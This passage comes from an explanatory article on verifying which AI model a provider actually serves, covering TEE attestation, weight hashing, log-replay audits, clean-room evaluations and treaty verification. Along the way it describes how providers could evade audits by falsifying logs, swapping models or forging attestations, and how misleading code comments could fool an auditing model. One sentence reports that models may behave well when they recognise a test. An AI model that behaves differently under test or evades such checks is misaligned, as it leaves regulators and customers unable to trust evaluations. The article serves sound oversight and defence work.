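Rare cheating is also hard to find. If a provider used a smaller model for one request in a million, and an audit of such an answer had a 42% chance of detecting the substitution, an auditor would need about seven million audits to have a 95% chance of catching the provider. If the provider used the smaller model only for one customer, an auditor using other accounts would never receive an answer from it.

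Anchuri and colleagues argue that heavy penalties can deter a rational provider even if each check is weak. This approach works well against a company trying to save money, because it has to cheat often to save much, but less well against someone who wants to sabotage a rival's code or mislead one official, since a single altered answer may be enough.

A customer who needs certainty about one answer has to ask for a full proof of that answer. The provider can produce the proof only if it still has the record, and IMMACULATE lets providers delete records after a set period if nobody has asked for an audit.

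## Attestation by trusted hardware

Specialised hardware can authenticate every answer a service gives with far less overhead than a cryptographic proof, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker. It provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, even with full control of the operating system. It can also sign an attestation, a report on the software running in the TEE.

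Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how customers of Cohere, a company that develops its own language models, can check such a report. On machines with AMD processors, the procedure is roughly this:

1. As the TEE starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, from the firmware to the program that serves the model. The combined result is called the measurement.
2. Software inside the TEE generates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
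3. The customer's program sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the public key.
4. The customer's program traces the signature to AMD, which built a secret key into the chip. The GPU signs a report of its own, traceable to Nvidia.
5. The program compares the measurement with a published value for the approved software. **This step does not need the weights.**
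6. If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt with the public key, so that only software inside the TEE can read it.

The random number stops a provider from reusing a report that it obtained before changing the software.

A measurement can cover many components because the processor folds each new hash into the previous result. If R is the current value and h is the hash of the next component, the new value is

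R′ = H(R, h)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing, removing or reordering any component changes the final value, and software that loads later has no practical way to restore the old one.

### Bringing the weights into the measurement

The measurement covers the software present at start-up, but a server loads its weights from disk afterwards. Without a further step, the report would look the same whichever model the server loaded.

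Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs open models inside TEEs, includes the weights in the attestation using a Merkle tree. It divides the weights file into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, repeating this last step until a single 32-byte root hash remains. A 140-gigabyte file has about 34 million blocks and needs four layers of hashes, which together take up about 0.8% of the file's size.

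Tinfoil puts the root hash in the operating system's start-up settings, which the processor measures. Whenever the serving program reads a block of weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks the block against the root hash and returns an error if the two don't match. The attestation therefore covers both the expected hash and the software that enforces it. By Tinfoil's own measurements, loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with these checks, but they don't slow the model down once its weights are in the GPU's memory.

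Anyone can download an open model's weights and recompute the root hash. The developer of a closed model would compute it privately, and customers would see only a fixed string. The developer could also encrypt the disk and release the key only to a TEE with the right attestation, which would hide the weights from the company that owns the machine.

Like any commitment, the string would show whether the weights had changed, but not whether they were the ones the company had promised. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes tying the string to a model that passed safety tests by running the tests inside a TEE, whose report would include the hash of the weights tested.

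Attestation can cover more of the specification than the proofs researchers have built so far. The same measurement can include the number format, the sampling code, a hidden prompt and the rule for choosing between models. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* says the company's router looks up the requested model in a table that is part of the router's own measurement. A developer could likewise include the classifier that decides when to switch models. The server can also keep using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has to set a threshold for rounding errors, because nobody recomputes the answer.

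### Anthropic's design keeps secrets

Most companies use TEEs for privacy, which requires a different design. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a system for running a model on a cloud company's machines. The developer encrypts the weights before storing them there. When the TEE starts, it sends an attestation to a key server, which checks that the TEE is running the approved program and returns the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can use. The program then decrypts the weights and loads the model. Customers can similarly encrypt the prompts they send to the TEE.

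The design protects the developer's weights from the cloud company and from customers. It can also protect customers' prompts and answers from the cloud company and the developer. It assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE. It is not meant to prove the model's identity to customers.

The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that can run different models without changes. Its measurement would be the same whichever model it loaded, so a customer could confirm that nobody had read a prompt but could not tell which model had answered it. The loader could fix this by hashing the weights after decrypting them and including the hash in its report.

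Cohere's service is further along, since customers can already verify it and every response comes with an attestation certificate. According to its guide, the measurements cover the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the "inference workload", the rules for running it, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The guide does not list the weights. Unless Cohere counts them as part of the workload, a customer could not use the certificate to tell whether the company had changed the model.

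### Reading an attestation

*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, a review published in August 2026, shows how much a genuine attestation can leave out. The reviewer, who wrote software for connecting to the private-inference service Venice, traced a request through Venice's system. The customer's program encrypts the prompt for a gateway in a TEE, which decrypts it and passes it to a second TEE and then to a GPU. The reviewer could verify the first two machines, but the measurement did not cover the serving software or the weights, so the attestation could not show which model answered.

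Another weakness was that the gateway assembled its code each time it started instead of running a fixed program with a known hash. An operator might also have been able to install an administrator login key, and the attestation did not show whether anyone had. The reviewer still considers the attestation much better evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs.

Andrew Miller's *Is private inference real yet?* runs automatic checks on several of these services every day. In its May 2026 results, only one of 22 entries passed every check that applied to it, although some failed only because the service was unreachable or returned no evidence. None of the checks covers the weights. On May 5, a customer-side program that compares model names detected a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 going to a Qwen model, a switch that the hardware checks listed on the site would not have revealed.

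Even a complete measurement does not show that the software it describes is secure. Miller's site reports that one group of models sold by the provider RedPill ran on a development version of the operating system, which let the operator log in as administrator. The processor had measured this software correctly, so a customer who checked only that the measurement matched the published value would have missed the problem.

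Settings can matter as much as code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the system Meta built to summarise private messages. The security company found several flaws, which Meta fixed, and warns that any input left out of the measurement can become a vulnerability. For a check on the model's identity, that input might be the setting for where the server loads its weights from.

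Customers also need to know who compiled the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if one party compiles it alone, the others can't be sure the finished program matches the source code they read. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Cohere says its code is open and reproducible. Tinfoil has GitHub compile its public code and records the resulting measurement in a public log.

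Attestation is harder for a developer that keeps its serving software secret. Its customers would see a hash of the weights and a hash of a program they couldn't inspect. That program might load the promised weights, pass the check, and answer with a different model. Someone the customers trust would have to read the source code and confirm that the program can't do this.

Finally, the attestation has to be tied to the answer. Encrypting the prompt to a key inside the TEE does this for the customer, provided that the software there runs the model itself or verifies the next machine before passing the prompt on. But the customer can't use a transcript of the connection as evidence in a dispute, because either side could have made it up afterwards. A signature on the answer solves this. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a signed receipt that contains a hash of the response. The receipt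 comes from Phala's gateway, so anyone who relies on it also has to follow the gateway's record of which machine ran the model.

AntSeed, a marketplace for AI services, plans to add signatures of this kind. It tells buyers that attestation verifies the environment, but that they need other evidence to know whether the advertised model is running in it.

### What it costs

The GPU calculates at its normal speed in confidential mode. Most of the delay comes from its exchanges with the main processor. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the same on an earlier generation of chips in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. Software has to encrypt data and commands and copy them through a shared staging area, which takes a roughly fixed time per step. A busy server spreads this time over many requests.

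Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, report tests that they ran for Tinfoil with confidential mode switched on and off. They served the open model Kimi K2.6 on eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, using a version of vLLM that nobody had adapted to this mode:

| Load | Increase in delay per token |
|---|---|
| 1 request, short prompts | 118% |
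| 4 requests, short prompts | 99% |
| 16 requests, long prompts | 69% |
| 32 requests, long prompts | 49% |

The overhead could be as low as 1% with serving software that Nvidia had adapted. For planning a heavily loaded service, Verma and Drean suggest allowing for about 14% on the older Hopper chips and 25–30% on the newer Blackwell ones. Speculative decoding adds overhead because it requires more exchanges between the processors; on a single Blackwell GPU, the overhead rose from 21–26% to about 70%.

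Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports smaller slowdowns for adapted software running a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load and prompt length. Only two of the 14 results reached the 98% of normal performance that Nvidia advertises, and the average loss was nearly 4%.

In studies from outside these companies, the slowdown from confidential mode also varies with the workload. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, measured less than 1% extra delay for a model with 32 billion weights given long inputs. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) studied servers that frequently swap models, which requires sending weights to the GPU each time. Those servers handled 45–70% more work without confidential mode.

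Even the worst of these figures is small compared with the overhead of FlashProve's proofs. Model size may be a bigger obstacle than speed. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. But the practical limit seems to be rising, since Tinfoil lists a configuration for Kimi K3, which is a 1.56-terabyte download.

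### Auditing ordinary servers with a TEE

A provider can also answer customers on ordinary GPUs and use a TEE only for audits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that does this for closed models. AFTUNE works for inference and for fine-tuning, in which a provider trains a model further on a customer's data.

The provider first publishes a hash of the model. As the server answers a request, it saves the activations that pass between groups of layers and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer later picks a group to check. A TEE on the provider's premises loads the weights for that group, recomputes its output from the saved input, and compares this with the saved output. The customer learns the result of the check but never sees the weights. Since the TEE handles one group at a time, the whole model doesn't have to fit in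 its memory.

For example, the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B make eight groups of four. If the provider had run another model throughout, all eight groups should fail, so a single check would be enough. If it had tampered with only one group, checking one group at random would have a one-in-eight chance of catching it.

The comparison has to allow for rounding, because the TEE and the GPU calculate differently. At 16-bit precision, Jin and colleagues found that rounding errors alone could be as large as deliberate changes that altered the model's output. They therefore recommend at least 32-bit precision, which made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. Commercial services usually run at 16 bits or fewer, so switching would be expensive. Higher precision may be unnecessary for catching a provider that only wants to save money, since activation fingerprints can detect 4-bit weights despite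 16-bit rounding. Jin and colleagues also note that a cheating provider would have little time to work out a well-hidden change while the customer waited for an answer.

They report what the records cost during fine-tuning, where saving and hashing them added 11–36% to the training time of two language models.

### The trust that remains

A customer who relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker's keys. Anyone who obtained a chip's secret key, or got the maker to certify a false one, could sign a report for any software. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, adds that the forger wouldn't need the chip. A dishonest provider might therefore need to break the protection only once to produce false reports for many machines.

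The customer must also trust the chip's design and firmware, which outsiders usually can't inspect, and the physical security of the building. Tinfoil says its service does not protect customers against hardware flaws or attacks that infer secrets from a machine's timing or power use. It acknowledges that researchers with physical access have broken the protections of both AMD and Intel chips, and that in one case they could forge attestations.

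Physical access matters particularly when the customer suspects the provider. An AI developer that rents its machines would probably need the cloud company's help to tamper with them, whereas one with its own data centres already has physical access. Google also designs its own AI chips, so an attestation signed only by Google's hardware would require customers to trust Google at every stage.

Renting also has a drawback, because customers may have to trust the cloud company instead of the chip. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, some cloud companies check the hardware's evidence with their own verification service and give customers the verdict.

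Defenders of the technology reply that known attacks generally require physical access and considerable resources. Tinfoil's reports include the firmware version, so a customer's program can refuse to connect to a machine with a known flaw, but this doesn't help against undisclosed flaws. The Venice reviewer adds that a chip maker would ruin its reputation if it helped a small AI company forge reports. This gives ordinary customers good reason not to worry much about collusion, but it is less reassuring when the provider is a government or one of the chip maker's largest customers.

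### Attestation between rival states

Gloria Z wrote the assessment as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international treaty to restrict AI development, but it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. The paper considers a case in which governments use TEEs to verify such a treaty and each state controls the machines that the others want to check. Vendor collusion and hidden backdoors would then be realistic threats, and states would be unlikely to rely only on chip makers based in a single country.

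Attestation also has a gap that better chips would not close by themselves. It describes the software in one TEE, and the operator can start a second one on the same machine, or leave other machines out of the scheme. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and secretly diverts 1% of their capacity. It would reach the treaty's strict threshold of 10^24 operations in

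10^24 / (100 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days. Inspectors would need other evidence to account for all the computing, such as measurements of electricity use and network traffic, or surprise tests of what is in a GPU's memory.

A regulator checking whether the public is getting the model that passed its safety tests faces a smaller version of this problem. Attestations from only some of a provider's machines would not show which model serves customers whose requests go to the rest.

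Gloria Z is nevertheless optimistic. Companies already have commercial reasons to build private AI services, and inspectors could reuse much of that work. Many of the known weaknesses look fixable with enough testing and effort, and open chip designs would let rival states examine the hardware they all depend on. The hardest problem is deciding who should create and certify the keys, because whoever does could forge the reports.

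## Auditors who are given access to the weights

Outsiders can't use replay because they lack the weights, but a provider can give an auditor access to the weights without publishing them. The auditor replays a sample of the provider's real answers and announces whether they match the promised model. Everyone else then has to trust the auditor instead of the provider.

If the auditor works on the provider's premises, the weights stay there, but the provider controls the machines and could rig them to report good scores. At a facility under joint control, each side can inspect the equipment, but the provider has to let a copy of the weights, its most valuable property, leave its premises. A sealed environment such as a trusted execution environment (TEE) hides each side's secrets from the other, but both sides have to trust the chip maker.

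### Replaying the provider's logs

The audit would have four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, and the auditor confirms that the copy it is using matches.
2. The provider logs every answer it serves. It commits to the complete log before it knows which entries the auditor will pick.
3. The auditor picks entries at random and replays them. **This step needs the weights.**
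4. The auditor publishes a verdict and keeps the weights, prompts and answers secret.

An honest provider can make the auditor's replay easier than replaying answers from a host of an open model, by handing over the seeds, the hidden prompts and the reasoning. It can also record the details that Cankaya's bit-exact replay requires, so the auditor doesn't need a threshold.

A dishonest provider can cheat at the first step by committing to the wrong model, as the company that sells model B as Heron could. The auditor can look for signs that the file isn't model A, such as by counting the weights or repeating the tests whose scores the company advertised. The best evidence would be a hash of A's weights from a safety institute that tested A before launch, because the auditor could check in seconds whether it matches the hash of the provider's file.

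Incomplete logs are harder to deal with. Suppose a service answers a million questions a day and uses a cheaper model for 100,000 of them. If it leaves those out of the log, the auditor could replay all 900,000 remaining entries and find nothing wrong.

The provider could also falsify entries by answering a customer with the cheap model, running the same prompt through the promised model at a quieter hour, and logging the second answer. Every entry would pass. Running both models costs more than honest service, so this would suit a provider that was short of capacity at busy times or wanted to hide altered answers, but not one trying to save money.

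Receipts make both frauds risky. The provider can send the customer, with each answer, a signed hash of its log entry, which includes the answer's text. It also publishes the root of a Merkle tree that covers the whole log every day, and customers can demand proof that their entries are in it. If a tenth of the entries are missing, 29 randomly chosen receipts have a 95% chance of including at least one for a missing entry. But a provider might omit only the entries of customers who never check, so the auditor should also buy answers through ordinary accounts and look for them in the log.

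Replay can catch a provider that served customers a cheaper model and loads the promised one only for the audit. If the log contains the answers customers received, the promised model's outputs won't match it. To pass, the provider must also falsify the log or rig the machine, for example by having it hash one file and replay the answers with another. Switching models works much better against an auditor who sends new test questions, because the provider can answer them with the model it loaded for the audit.

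The public can't recompute the auditor's verdict, and an auditor that depends on the provider for its fees has a reason to be lenient. A "pass" means little without the dates, the hash of the weights, the number of answers replayed and the threshold, all of which the auditor can publish without exposing the model. If the provider keeps the log, a second auditor can repeat the check.

Logs contain customers' private conversations, and an auditor may also need to read secret serving code. *Auditor in a box* describes a way to limit what people see. Both sides agree on a set of commands in advance, and an open-source language model running inside a TEE carries them out on the private data. *Auditor in a box* proposes using this for recurring checks on an AI company's internal practices. Such a model could perhaps read a provider's code and report whether the code loads the promised weights.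 But the model could make mistakes, and a provider could plant misleading comments in the code to fool it.

### Clean rooms for secret weights and secret tests

Auditors often need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to answer them. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a "verifiable clean room" that protects both sides. The developer brings its weights and serving software, and the auditor brings test questions and a program to run them. Both agree on the computation, which runs inside a TEE, and the auditor receives only the results. Attestation lets both sides confirm what ran.

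Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, designed the audit system and ran it on Tinfoil's machines. The system gives the auditor limited access to the model's inner workings. The auditor can record activations, alter them to see how the answers change, and see which parts of the model handle each token. Other controls restrict and monitor what leaves the clean room, because enough detailed measurements could reveal the weights.

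In the trial, which Tinfoil reported in June 2026, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the overhead of confidential mode at 33–38%. Their breakdown gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1 itself, and the higher figure seems to come from another model, whose timings they list in full:

| Software | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Increase |
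|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| vLLM without recorded instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| The same, with the auditor's tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Most of the overhead arises because the auditor's tool makes the main processor send every instruction to the GPU separately, and confidential mode adds a delay to each exchange. Generating one token takes hundreds of instructions. vLLM normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. The tool, vllm-lens, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute, copies out activations with small pieces of Python code that run between the layers. Replaying a recording would skip that code, so the tool turns recording off.

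These percentages leave out the slowdown from turning recording off. In the table, a run in the full clean room takes nearly five times as long as one in ordinary vLLM without confidential mode. That may be acceptable for an occasional audit. An auditor who only wanted to replay answers would need the model's logits but not its inner activations, so they could probably leave recording on. With recording on, confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by just 6.7%.

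*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* presents a similar design. It concludes that the confidential hardware is ready for production use, but that the layer that exposes a model's internal signals without revealing its weights still needs to be built and tested.

Google DeepMind has since tried a simpler arrangement on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced tests in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and the benchmarking group MLCommons used unpublished safety prompts, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

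The software for these tests came from OpenMined, a non-profit that had run an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes that trial as keeping Anthropic's weights hidden from the institute and the institute's biology questions hidden from Anthropic. But according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

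In the Gemini tests, both sides did have secrets, but the TEE was in Google's own cloud. The evaluators therefore relied on the TEE's protections to keep their questions from Google.

McCann-Sayles and Verma write that auditors in a clean room know they are testing the correct weights, which is true only if "correct" means the file both sides agreed to test. A developer could bring model A to the clean room and serve its customers model B, and the clean room's attestation would still be genuine.

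### Linking the tested model to the served one

*Attestable Audits*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge, closes this gap by running both the test and the public service inside TEEs:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. A TEE starts up and proves what software it is running. The provider sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test.
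3. The TEE runs the test and lets out only one overall result. It signs a record containing that result, a hash of the weights and a hash of the test, then publishes the record in a public log.
4. A second TEE, which will serve customers, downloads this record and includes it in its own attestation. The provider sends it the weights. The TEE hashes them and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the record.
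5. A customer sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes with a signed statement that ties together the weights' hash, the prompt, the answer and the test result. **The customer does not need the weights to check it.**

Each answer comes with its own evidence, so nobody has to sample logs. A customer who received a harmful answer could show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the test.

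Any update to the model changes the hash and breaks the link, so the provider can't serve the new version this way until it has gone through the test and a new record is in the log. An automated test might delay a release by only a few hours, but a test that took human experts months would be impractical for a provider that updated its model every few weeks. A provider that discovered a dangerous flaw would have to either keep serving the flawed version or withdraw it until the corrected one passed.

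The old record also stays valid for the old weights, so unless customers require a recent record, a provider could return to an earlier version with known flaws and still show them a genuine pass.

Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing uses a more flexible link. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes its public attestation policy, which lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Such a list can include several versions, so updates need not interrupt the service. However, being listed shows only that someone approved a version, so customers would need separate evidence that it had passed a test.

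*Attestable Audits* lets a provider test a compressed copy of a model, which fits more easily into a TEE, and then serve the full model without testing it separately. A TEE makes the compressed copy and publishes a record linking the hashes of the two versions. Testing only the copy weakens the guarantee, because the two versions can behave differently. In the researchers' tests, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam and the 16-bit version scored 58.9%, though the set-ups also differed in other ways. The two versions were closer on safety, giving toxic replies in 2.4% and 2.6% of cases.

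The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are TEEs without GPUs. On 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, it generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares a GPU with a CPU outside the enclave, and the enclave adds a further factor of 2.2. The researchers expect TEEs with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and Nvidia's confidential mode has since had much lower overhead than that in most tests.

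The provider could repeat the process on hardware from several makers and let customers choose which attestation to trust, so that they depend less on a single maker (Amazon, in the prototype). But the weights and the test questions would then be on all of those machines, and a flaw in any one could leak both.

A pass can also be weak evidence of how a model normally behaves, because the model may behave well when it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to address this. Clean rooms with tools such as vllm-lens could give them that access.

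### Checks between rival states

Governments that distrust each other may be unable to agree on an auditor. Cankaya assumes that the inspected state will cheat unless it is likely to get caught, and so has the inspecting state rerun a sample of the declared computations on its own hardware.

MIRI, where Cankaya works, has also published a broader design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Devices called network taps record traffic on the cables as evidence of what the machines did, so the inspecting state doesn't have to rely on logs that the owner could edit. Inspectors guard the site and check that the equipment is wired correctly, but they don't need to examine the inside of the chips.

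The evidence is evaluated separately, on computers with no connection to the outside world. Powerful machines rerun the computations, while separate small, simple devices hash data, compare results and control what information leaves. The system's security depends on these simple devices, which are much easier to inspect than a modern GPU. No chip needs to be trusted by both states.

The replay machines hold the inspected state's secrets, which makes it difficult to decide who should supply the machines. If the inspecting state does, it can trust the results, but it might use the machines to steal the weights. The inspected state's secrets are safer if it supplies the machines itself, but then the inspectors can't be sure what the machines are running.

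Strict limits on what leaves the replay site can protect the weights. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each contains 8 × 10^12 bits. If a spy could get only 1,000 bits per second past the controls, stealing the model would take

8 × 10^12 / 1,000 = 8 × 10^9 seconds

or about 250 years. But a 5,000-character description of a better training method would take 40 seconds. A sensitive message from a user would take even less.

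It is also unclear how inspectors would recognise forbidden work. A treaty might let states run existing models but restrict the training of new ones. Replay can confirm that a declared program produced the recorded output, but it doesn't show whether the program was training a model or running one, since both can be replayed exactly. Inspectors who can read the program may be able to tell, unless its owner has disguised it. The states could instead agree on a list of permitted weights and programs, but they would need a procedure for adding new models.

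Several other questions remain open:

- How much would it cost to make inference exactly reproducible on the largest services, and would the cost stay low as the software changes?
- How much hidden information could still leave a monitored site, for example through the timing of messages?
- Could the inspected state prove a sample of its computations in zero knowledge, which would avoid handing over its secrets, and could it do so for the largest models?
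- How much computing power would remain at sites that the inspectors don't know about?

Like attestation, replay cannot cover machines left out of the scheme, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of the world's AI chips.

### What auditors have to check under present rules

Outside auditing of AI companies is about to expand in the United States. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and a board committee oversees the process.

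The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire, by December 31, an external auditor "to monitor model safety" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

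The commitments, as reported, do not mention checking that customers receive the model the company tested. An auditor could reasonably include this check, since controls on a model are of little use if customers are served a different one. But each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wanted logs of the answers customers received would probably have to negotiate for them.

Government reviews before release have the same gap. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a US executive order from June 2026 provides for a 30-day review of powerful models before they reach the public. If the reviewer kept a hash of the weights, later auditors could compare it with the model in service. Otherwise, they would have to rely on the company's word about which model the government had seen.

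Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper, which concerns tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, also reports that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Access for such tests would not by itself give an evaluator the seeds, hidden prompts and logs needed to check the service after deployment.

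Several of the largest developers are based in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they use outside evaluators. It does not require them to hire an auditor or to show that the model in service is the one they assessed.
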